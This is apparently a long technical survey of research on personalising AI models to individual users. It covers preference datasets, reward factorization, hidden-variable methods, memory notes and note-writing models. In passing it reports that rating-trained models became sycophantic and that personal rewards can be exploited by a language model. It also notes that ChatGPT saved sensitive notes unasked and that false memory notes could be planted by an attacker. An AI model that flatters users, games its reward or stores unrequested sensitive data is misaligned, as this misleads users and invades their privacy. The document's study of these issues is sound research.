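Which answer does more good overall depends on how strongly people feel, which a comparison doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. A chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to leave it out.

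Pooled comparisons don't in general rank answers by their average value to users, even with unlimited data. They do under some conditions, for example if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Aiyer and Shao show that it helps to ask the same person to compare the same two models on the same task several times, because the results reveal how strong that person's preference is. The number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the models get closer in average value. Adding more users who vote once each can't replace these repeats.

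### PRISM: ratings linked to identified people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) aimed to record who held each preference. In late 2023, they used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The full group still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

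Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings, each linked to one person's profile under a pseudonym.

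Some of the disagreement was between regions. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. But people also disagreed within a single country. When the Americans' favourite model appeared beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Differences in what people asked don't explain all of this. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among participants who had asked practically the same thing, such as seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists.

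Opinion surveys suggest that most disagreement is within groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and only 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. The remaining variation is among people with the same political views, although some of it comes from careless answers. Even on a political subject, a group label can reveal little about a person, though chatbot ratings may follow a different pattern.

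Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether learning about individuals improves a model for them. They used PRISM's ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a numerical profile for each person, which was placed in front of every prompt. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original Llama model, and one whose prompt included a written description of the participant.

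Participants liked the personal version's first answer best in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version's in 28.5%, the original model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the personal version 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and 1.5 points higher than the pooled version. About three quarters of the improvement over the original therefore came from pooled ratings, much as with Microsoft's Clutter.

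The claim that most people's rankings bear no relation to the average seems doubtful, because training on other people's preferences would then have helped much less than it did.

The small gap may understate how much personal tastes matter. The ratings were two years old, although 92% of participants agreed that their written wishes for AI behaviour still fitted them. The pooled model may also have picked up some personal tastes indirectly, because people with different tastes ask different questions. Participants' choices were also noisy. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, even though they gave both judgments in the same session. This noise hides part of any benefit from personalisation.

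### Should models learn personal or pooled preferences?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. The argument is strongest for people who differ from the majority in several ways at once. Someone who wants more formal, detailed and cautious answers than most people gets a model that is wrong for her in all three respects. A personal model could serve her better without making anything worse for the majority.

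One objection is that pooled models are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them. Gârbacea replies that these people have never tried a personal alternative, so their satisfaction is weak evidence. Participants in PRISM-X did try one and on average liked it only slightly more, which weakens the reply. But an average can hide a large gain for a few people with unusual tastes, who are Gârbacea's main concern.

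Kirk, who led both PRISM studies and co-wrote an article on the benefits, risks and bounds of fitting models to individuals, worries about which preferences a model should satisfy. The original PRISM paper discusses whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. People may want things that harm them, such as a chatbot that poses as human, or things that conflict with other people's interests. On this view, a user's preferences can't be the only limit on what the model does.

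PRISM-X provides evidence for the first concern. The two versions trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the other models, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. They also behaved more like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits, even after Kirk and colleagues allowed for length. A model that learns from quick judgments will therefore learn to flatter, whether or not flattery is good for people over months of use. Pooled training has the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer one shared model.

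Gârbacea accepts that personalisation needs limits and proposes "bounded personalization". Users could freely change style, tone, length and technical level, since these choices mainly affect themselves. Personalisation on sensitive or value-laden topics would need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to others would stay the same for everyone. Public deliberation would set these limits, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values.

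The two sides therefore agree that users shouldn't control everything, and disagree mostly about how much is safe to leave to them. Gârbacea lists tone among the things clearly appropriate to personalise, but tone is a difficult case because flattery is partly a matter of tone, and PRISM-X suggests that people reward flattery.

Critics also fear that nobody could hold a developer to account if each user's model behaved differently. Gârbacea answers that common rules can apply to all versions, and that shared models already behave inconsistently. Common rules solve part of the problem, but an auditor would still have to check that the rules hold for many user profiles, which is more work than testing one model.

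Some methods fall between one model for everyone and one for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Pooling everyone's feedback blurs real differences, but a separate model for each person has too little data to learn from. One of the paper's compromises is to group people with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* applies a related idea to rankings. It requires that no large group of users prefer a model outside the top ranks to every model within them. In simulations based on Arena votes, the usual Bradley–Terry ranking could break this rule.

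Neither compromise would help someone with an idiosyncratic preference, such as the colleague who wants her drafts on Monday. Her case is easy under Gârbacea's rules because the order of her inbox mainly affects her. Personalized political news would fall into the middle category, where the system would need safeguards and should still expose her to views that differ from her own.

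## Reward factorization: learning one person's preferences from a few answers

Training a separate reward model for each person takes far more comparisons than most people will ever give. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) propose a method, PReF, that avoids this problem. They assume that people differ mainly in how much they care about the same few qualities. A developer can then learn the qualities from many users and estimate only a handful of weights for each new user.

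The reward for user u is a weighted sum:

r(x, y, u) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of feature scores for answer y to prompt x, and is the same for every user. λ_u is user u's list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature score by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the chance that this user prefers one answer to another.

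### Three messages and two users

Shenfeld and colleagues built PReF for chatbot answers, but the formula works equally well for incoming messages. Suppose there are three features: whether a message concerns money, whether it comes from someone close to the user, and whether it sets a deadline. User A has weights (2, 0.5, 1) and user B has (0, 2, 0.5). Each receives an invoice, a note from a sister and a deadline notice.

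| Message | Features | Score for A | Score for B | Score with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sister's note | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Deadline notice | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A's order is invoice, deadline, sister, and B's is sister, deadline, invoice. The averaged weights give sister, invoice, deadline, which neither wants. This order puts the deadline notice last, though both would put it second.

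An aggregate reward fitted to their choices has the same fault. If A and B compare every pair equally often and choose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes, their pooled choices favor the sister's note over the invoice 53% of the time, the sister's note over the deadline notice 60% of the time, and the invoice over the deadline notice 55% of the time. The pooled order is again sister, invoice, deadline.

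The weights also apply to messages that nobody has rated. A close friend's request to repay a loan has both the money feature and the close-person feature, so it scores 2.5 for A and 2 for B.

### Learning the features from many users

The features in this example have names, but PReF has to learn its own from the training data. This data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. Factorization means finding a short list of numbers for each row and each column so that the lists, multiplied together, reproduce the table as well as possible. Each row's list contains that user's weights, and each column's list contains the differences between the two answers' features.

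Training has three steps:

1. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising a table by its main patterns, gives a rough first version of both lists.
2. A neural network learns to predict the feature scores from the text, so that it can also score new answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used a small language model with half a billion parameters.
3. Training adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

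Training starts from the rough first version because the features and the weights depend on each other, and training from random numbers can settle on a poor solution. Without the rough version, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. The penalty sets the scale of the feature scores and weights, which the choices alone can't determine because doubling every score and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged.

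Many other sets of features fit the same choices equally well, so a learned feature needn't match anything a person would name. To interpret the features, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest along each main direction. GPT-4 produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled traits the researchers had built into their data. More features allow finer distinctions but require more answers from each user. With 40 answers per user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

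### Choosing what to ask a new user

Once the features are fixed, estimating a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. A penalty of (β/2)‖λ‖², where ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, stops a few answers from producing extreme weights.

Suppose a new user prefers the sister's note to the invoice. With β = 0.5, the best-fitting weights are about (−0.52, 0.52, 0), and the predicted chance that she would make the same choice again is 74%. The weight for deadlines is still zero because the question didn't involve them.

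PReF picks the next question by its uncertainty, √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between the two answers' features. The matrix H records how much the earlier answers have revealed about each direction:

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer, and I is the identity matrix. Questions with predictable answers add little to the sum because their p(1 − p) is close to zero. In the example, all three pairs of messages start with an uncertainty of 2. Her first answer lowers the uncertainty to 1.50 for the pair she judged, but only to 1.89 for the two pairs that include the deadline notice. The next question should therefore include the deadline notice.

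A chatbot can go further and write two answers that differ most where the user's weights are least certain. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. An email assistant would have less freedom because it could only ask about existing messages.

For triage, the system can now score the messages and sort them. A chatbot also has to write text that fits the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two ways to do this without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the system shows the one with the highest reward for this user. Value-augmented sampling changes the word probabilities as the model writes, favouring words that are likely to lead to a high reward.

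### Tests on simulated and real users

Most of the evidence for PReF comes from simulated users. For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven qualities, each with two opposite traits, such as verbose and concise. Each simulated user liked two traits, which gave 84 users, and GPT-4o made 100 comparisons in the role of each user.

The other dataset used the prompts and participant descriptions from PRISM, but not the participants' own choices. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants had each held their own conversations. GPT-4o therefore simulated their choices from the descriptions, with 50 simulated people judging each pair and about 110,000 choices in all.

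On both datasets, PReF predicted new users' choices better than a pooled reward model after only five answers from each user. With fewer than ten answers, its score on a standard ranking measure was 10 to 15% higher. Its responses also beat the language model's ordinary responses more often than the pooled model's did, by about 10% on the PRISM prompts and more than 25% on Attributes.

A separate model for each user did badly with so little data. It needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF and more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

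Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an AI. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. GPT-4o again stood in for the participants.

These simulations are biased in PReF's favour. PReF assumes that a few features explain everyone's choices, which is true by design in Attributes because each simulated user has two fixed traits from a list of fourteen. The simulated users also answer far more consistently than the people who gave different answers to the same question three days apart.

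Shenfeld and colleagues ran one test on real people, 28 volunteers who were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers in 30 pairs. PReF learned from the first 15 choices, using the features from Attributes. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came straight from GPT-4o and the other was a revised version of it. GPT-4o wrote many revisions with random traits, and PReF selected the one with the highest reward for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). Some nearly always preferred it, and others were almost indifferent.

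This result is encouraging, but the test had no comparison using weights averaged across users. If most volunteers liked concise answers, for example, revisions selected with those weights might have won nearly as often. The 67% win rate therefore measures the benefit of selecting revisions by reward, and personalization may account for only part of it.

### Inferring a hidden variable

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder network is trained to read several of a user's comparisons and estimate a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes her choices differ from other people's. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the reward becomes r(x, y, z), which isn't assumed to be a weighted sum.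 A new user's comparisons go through the encoder once, with no further fitting.

The encoder returns a range of plausible values for z, which narrows as evidence accumulates. VPL can therefore also pick informative questions. Training maximises

E[log P(choices | z)] − D(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the encoder's estimate q for one user more the further it moves from p, a distribution shared by all users. Beyond the data used in ordinary reward-model training, this requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

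Comparisons determine differences in reward but not a common scale, so the rewards learned for one user can be much larger than those learned for another. Poddar and colleagues found that this mismatch can disrupt the later training of a system that serves many users, such as the simulated robots in their experiments, so they replaced the raw rewards with bounded scores. On language datasets with conflicting preferences, they report improvements of 10 to 25% over earlier methods.

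The penalty can also prevent the method from personalizing. It is smallest when the encoder gives every user the same estimate, so a flexible reward model with little data per user may do best by ignoring z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can collapse into a single reward model in this way. To prevent this, they invent a counterpart to each user who makes the opposite choices, and use the contrast between the two to guide the encoder.

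In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison on Attributes, VPL and PReF were about equal after five answers, at 78% and 77%. VPL then levelled off at 80%, while PReF rose to 85% after 20 answers. PAL, which represents each user as a point and scores a response by its distance from that point, reached only 61%.

### Reading past choices and reasoning about them

A language model can also read a user's past choices directly. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that explains its scores in text. The model reads some of the user's earlier choices and any preferences she has stated, writes a short description of her, lists weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. The criteria depend on the situation; for example, a user may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones at home.

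Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples written by OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the user's choice and for writing criteria that matched her stated wishes. The last stage added harder comparisons. In use, the model can repeat the whole analysis several times and average the scores, including some based on the choices of similar users.

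The test data came from real Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. With 8-billion-parameter models, P-GenRM predicted 72.7% of the Arena choices and 65.3% of the PRISM choices, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled reward model. Averaging 16 analyses of the user's own history and 8 based on similar users raised P-GenRM's results to 75.9% and 68.1%. With only the similar users' histories, accuracy on the Arena data fell to 66.9%, so the person's own choices mattered.

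These are some of the best results for a personal reward model on real choices. However, both datasets include only users selected because their preferences looked suitable for personalisation, so the gain would probably be smaller for everyone else. The method also takes a lot of computation for triage. For each email, PReF needs one pass through a small network and a short sum, while P-GenRM in its best setting would write 24 analyses.

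Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that simple choices don't give such a model all the information it needs. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, stays wrong about some new users even with unlimited examples. This is because choices become nearly unanimous as a preference gets stronger. If two answers differ by 1 on a single feature, a user with a weight of 2 picks the higher one 88% of the time. Doubling the weight to 4 raises that only to 98%. The simplified transformer can only multiply the average choice by a fixed number, so it can't be right about both users.

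Sun and colleagues suggest adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But their proof covers only a single-layer network with simplified attention, so it doesn't support their claim that the problem persists in more expressive transformers. Logistic regression can recover both weights from enough of the same choices.

### What happened on real preferences

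*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested PReF, VPL, PAL and other methods on real choices by PRISM's participants. The models were trained on 1,232 people with about 22 comparisons each, then adapted to 139 new people with about 15 each. None of the personalized methods beat the pooled reward model. In the main test, which used one comparison per new user, the pooled model was right 77.9% of the time and PReF 74.3%. On all the new users' test comparisons, the pooled model was right 64.5% of the time and PReF 62.7%.

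Zhang and colleagues had also tested VPL and PAL, and both lost to the pooled model by a wider margin:

| Method | All PRISM test users (Rezk and colleagues) | Selected PRISM users (Zhang and colleagues) | Selected Arena users (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.5% | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| PReF | 62.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PAL | 62.5% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 60.3% | 58.3% | 58.1% |
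| P-GenRM | not tested | 65.3% | 72.7% |

The test conditions were difficult for PReF. Its simulated version of PRISM had 50 judgments for every pair of answers, but real participants rarely judged the same pair, so the table of users and pairs was almost empty. Rezk and colleagues also had to change how training starts, because they wanted a reward for unfinished sentences. The test is still realistic for chatbots, because their users don't normally judge the same answers either. PReF may suit an email service better, since many people receive the same newsletters and company-wide announcements.

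Factorization did work on another dataset in the same study, in which each user preferred one of two simple styles of summary. Each of the ten training users had supplied about 2,100 comparisons. LoRE, a close relative of PReF that also combines shared scores with personal weights, was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the pooled model. PReF was right only 65.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between runs.

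Rezk and colleagues also found that a reward model that predicts choices well doesn't necessarily help a language model write. They had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured the overlap with the researchers' own titles. When used to guide a 7-billion-parameter language model, a pooled reward model with 85% accuracy and LoRE with 66% both led to an overlap of 46%. Putting eight relevant past examples from the researcher in the prompt gave 49%. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, even though the overlap had barely improved.

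Overlap with an existing title is a narrow test, because a person might prefer a title she wouldn't have written. The result still matters for chatbots, but less for triage, where the messages already exist and the main task is predicting the user's choice.

General reward models don't predict individual preferences well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) tested such models, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models didn't always do better. In the InternLM family of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter one in all three domains.

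### When personal models help, and what they can cost

The gain from personalization depends on how often people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The five real people in a dataset of Reddit summaries disagreed on 49% of the comparisons, but the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81 to 87% of the time. Nearly all the methods, including the pooled model, performed about equally on this dataset. On P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users were designed to have opposite preferences, accuracy differed between methods by up to 36%.

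The third dataset was *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), in which existing reward models stand in for users. One of its eight simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly, a separate model for this user predicted them well, and a shared model with a learned profile for each user only partly captured them.

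Dong and colleagues describe separate models as a strong baseline, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found them nearly useless. The amount of data explains most of this difference, since Dong and colleagues' users had supplied thousands of comparisons and Shenfeld and colleagues' between 5 and 40. Even with Dong and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing information between users improved accuracy by up to 6%.

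Dong and colleagues also found that personalising a reward model can lower its scores on safety and reasoning. They took a model that already scored well on both and trained it further on one user's preferences. Training on the two synthetic datasets made it better at predicting the user's choices but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. Training on the Reddit summaries, where there was little to learn about individuals, hardly changed the scores.

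A reward model with this problem may give high scores to unsafe answers, and a chatbot trained on it could learn to produce them. PReF may be less risky because it changes only a few weights per user and leaves the features unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues report no safety test. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe outputs. It also warns that a reward learned from little feedback can exaggerate a user's preferences and is easier for a language model to exploit.

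### How diverse the users must be

Shenfeld and colleagues' results conflict with those of Rezk and colleagues, so *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) asks when this kind of learning can succeed. It assumes that PReF's formula is correct but that both the features and the weights are unknown. It measures regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top choice isn't her best one. An efficient learner makes its mistakes early, so its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

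Kang proves that a simple learner achieves this if the users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights reveal every feature error that could change someone's best response.

Users A and B from the earlier example aren't diverse enough to reveal every error. Suppose the model's features for a message are 0.875 too low for money, 0.5 too low for a close person and 2 too high for a deadline. A's score changes by 2 × (−0.875) + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 1 × 2 = 0, and B's changes by 2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 2 = 0. Neither user's choices can reveal the error, and adding more users with the same weights as A or B wouldn't help. For a third user who cares only about deadlines, with weights (0, 0, 1), the model would score the message 2 points too high, and her choices would reveal the mistake.

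With these three users, any error in the features changes at least one person's score. The same is true for any group of users whose weights span all the features, meaning that no combination of errors cancels out for everybody.

The theorem helps explain why factorization can work with some groups of users and fail with others, but it doesn't settle the dispute over PRISM. It covers a fixed group of users over a long run, while PReF is meant for newcomers who have given only 15 answers. In Kang's simulations, regret levelled off as predicted, but the users were invented and satisfied the condition. The simulations therefore don't show whether PRISM's participants are diverse enough.

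Kang also claims that diversity is necessary, and that without it regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This claim is less convincing because the proof assumes that every user's best answer beats the second-best by at least a fixed margin. Two models with almost identical scores must then recommend the same answer, which seems to rule out the ambiguous cases that the argument depends on.

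How well PReF handles an idiosyncratic preference depends largely on whether it has learned the right features from other people's choices. It can represent an unusual mix of common tastes, such as a strong interest in both invoices and family news. The colleague who reads drafts on Monday is a harder case. If nobody else in the training data puts drafts off, the network may never learn a feature that separates them from other work email. Then no set of weights can represent her preference, even though she could explain it to an assistant in one sentence.

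## ChatGPT's memory: written notes about the user

An assistant can keep a written note of the colleague's Monday habit even if it can't learn the habit from other people's choices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this kind of memory, in which an assistant keeps notes about a user between conversations and adds them to its prompt.

### How a note reaches the model

Memory works in four steps:

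1. During a chat or afterwards, a model picks out facts and preferences that may be useful later and writes them down.
2. The service stores these notes with the user's account, outside the model.
3. When the user sends a new request, the service looks for notes that bear on it.
4. It adds those notes to the prompt, and the model answers.

The model's weights are the same for everyone. Two people who ask the same question get different answers because the model receives different text. OpenAI may later train on a user's chats if she leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, but that training changes the shared model, not a personal copy.

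ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, introduces a stronger version of this process, which also revises notes as they go out of date. Serving free users now takes about a fifth of the computation it used to.

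OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* lists several kinds of personal information that can shape an answer. ChatGPT writes some notes about the user automatically. The user can also write custom instructions about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. When they seem relevant, ChatGPT can draw on connected sources other than notes, such as the user's Gmail account or uploaded files. The older "saved memories" include both what the user asked ChatGPT to remember and what ChatGPT added on its own.

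ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the result is likely to help. This is a weakness for triage, because a note about Monday mornings has no effect on Thursday's draft if the search doesn't find it. Gmail's personal weights, by contrast, entered the score of every email.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and it reports progress on all three. In the recall test it describes, the model earns a reward for using the relevant fact correctly. Such a test can detect when the model forgets a fact, but not when it brings up a fact where it isn't relevant.

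### What 2,050 notes contained

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and the notes came from 65 of them. Nearly all 80 lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. The files record when ChatGPT updated its notes, so Dash and colleagues could match each note to the message that triggered it.

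Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request. A search for set phrases probably misses some requests, such as "from now on, answer in French", but it would have to miss a great many for most notes to have been requested. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of notes without a detectable request, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search allowed for typing errors and covered several languages.

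Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label what the notes contained, and two of them labelled a sample by hand as a check. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human labels only 74% of the time on average. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include almost every note in a named account. The 28% is probably closer to the share of notes with an obvious personal detail, such as a name or an occupation.

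About 35% of participants had a note about their health. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* states that the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details such as health unless the user asks, but that training evidently doesn't always work. Zaman and Hoque add that ChatGPT's notes tend to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, which is worse than storing what the user said.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, and it agreed with the human labels for this category 93% of the time. Most of these notes were less intrusive than the category's name suggests. Nearly three quarters of them, or about 38% of all the notes, recorded a desire, which includes the ordinary preferences and goals that a personalised assistant needs to know. Others were more intrusive, such as one recording that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

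Most notes were faithful to the conversation. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Dash and colleagues' headline figure of 84% is the average share of a note's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. Common words will match by chance, so the ratings are better evidence of faithfulness.

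In one doubtful note, ChatGPT recorded that a participant likes Nirvana after the participant asked for "bands like Nirvana". That is a sensible guess, but the participant could have been choosing music for someone else. A wrong note can affect every later request about music, not just the answer in one chat. An attacker who gets a false note into the memory can also influence later answers.

All these notes come from the older saved-memory system. The newer background process may produce a different mix.

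### Do notes make answers fit better?

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, tested memory on 2,500 long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The model DeepSeek-v3.2 drafted notes about each user, and human annotators corrected them to make an answer key. There were four tasks:

1. **Extraction.** The model writes notes from a conversation. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if it finds most of the notes in the key and adds few others. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.2 did best, at 0.67.
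2. **Updating.** The model revises its notes after a new conversation. GPT-5.2 came first with an F1 score of 0.78.
3. **Retrieval.** The model has to find the relevant note among up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 still found it 95% of the time with 1,000, compared with 53% for Llama 4 Maverick and 21% for an ordinary keyword search.
4. **Use.** The model answers a new request from the same user, and DeepSeek-v3.2 judges how well the answer fits.

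DeepSeek-v3.2 might have had an advantage in extraction, since it drafted the answer key and graded the results. Weaker models had trouble with anything the user only implied. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the directly stated notes but 0.3% of the implied ones. Such a model would probably miss the colleague's Monday habit if she never mentioned it.

For the fourth task, Xiao and colleagues also combined GPT-4.1-mini with seven memory systems from other research groups. The table gives results for two of them, EverMemOS and Mem0. The table's first two rows come from the extraction task.

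| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With EverMemOS | With Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key's notes it found | 36% | 93% | 69% |
| Share of its own notes that matched the key | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Used known facts about the user | 41% | 72% | 26% |
| Followed the user's preferences | 50% | 79% | 41% |
| Kept role-play apart from real facts | 26% | 17% | 16% |
| Respected earlier constraints | 79% | 73% | 80% |
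| Emotional fit, from 1 to 5 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 1.88 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that remembering more doesn't guarantee better-fitting answers. Both systems found far more notes than the model alone, yet Mem0 made the model worse at following preferences. All seven systems lowered emotional fit and made the model more likely to confuse fiction with fact. For example, a middle-aged user who once played a student in a story might find the student's details in his CV.

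However, among the memory systems, those that found more of the key's notes generally followed preferences better. Mem0 probably lost to the model alone because the model alone could use the full conversation, while Mem0 relied on incomplete notes. In a real service with years of chats, rereading everything for each request would be too expensive, so this comparison puts memory systems at an unfair disadvantage.

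When Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the relevant notes from the answer key, its emotional fit rose from 2.79 to 3.21. This suggests that the harm came from poor or badly chosen notes, not from using notes as such. The exact figures need some caution because Xiao and colleagues report F1 scores of both 0.54 and 0.30 for GPT-4.1-mini's extraction in different comparisons, and their judge fully or partly agreed with human experts on 83% of the answers in the fourth task.

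Among the larger models, Gemini 3 Flash followed preferences 75% of the time but kept role-play apart from real facts only 30% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on preferences (58%) but better on role-play (84%). GPT-5.2 did reasonably well on both, with 70% and 66%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Training a model to write useful notes

A model that summarises a user's history won't necessarily write a summary that is useful to another model. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a small model to write summaries that help predict the user's choices. Users share both this model and the generator, a second model that answers with the summary in its prompt.

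For each user, the first model writes eight candidate summaries from a few of her past choices. Each candidate is then scored on a comparison between an answer y₁ that she preferred and an answer y₂ that she rejected. The score depends on how far the summary z moves the generator towards her choice:

d = β × [log(P(y₁ | x, z) / P₀(y₁ | x)) − log(P(y₂ | x, z) / P₀(y₂ | x))]

P is the probability the generator gives an answer when it has the summary, P₀ is the probability a fixed reference model gives that answer without the summary, and β sets the scale. The Bradley–Terry curve turns d into the probability of her choice. The summary's reward is the logarithm of that probability, and reinforcement learning makes summaries with higher rewards more likely.

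If β is 0.1, a summary that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10 gives d = 2, or a probability of 88%. A summary that changes neither log-probability gives 50%. Praise for the user's curiosity would not raise the probability unless it helped to tell the two answers apart.

Chen and colleagues tested the summaries with an untrained generator on three datasets of simulated users. GPT-4o, which could see each user's true description, compared the personalised answers with ordinary ones. The percentages show how often the personalised answers won:

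| Information in the prompt | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past choices in full | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Ordinary summary | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| POPI summary | 64% | 81% | 55% |

Giving the model all the evidence was often no better than giving it none. In the explanations test, the past choices took up about 3,175 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), an ordinary summary 536 and a POPI summary 53. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary summaries cut to 79 tokens won only 48% of the time. For a user who wanted explanations suited to a child, the trained model specified "child-centric language and simple definitions".

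That example also shows that the explanations test was fairly easy, because its users differed in level of education, which a short phrase can describe. The role-play users had complicated personalities, and their past choices revealed little about them. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, POPI's summaries moved the untrained generator towards the user's preferred answer in 55% of cases when the input mixed several kinds of information. With only past choices or only the user's own posts, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

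The summaries also worked with other companies' models. Across eight models not used in the training, answers written with the summaries won 71% of the time on explanations, 80% on reviews and 53% on role-play. With Claude Sonnet 4, though, the role-play answers won only 38% of the time, so a summary that helps one model can make another's answers worse.

### Selecting the values that matter

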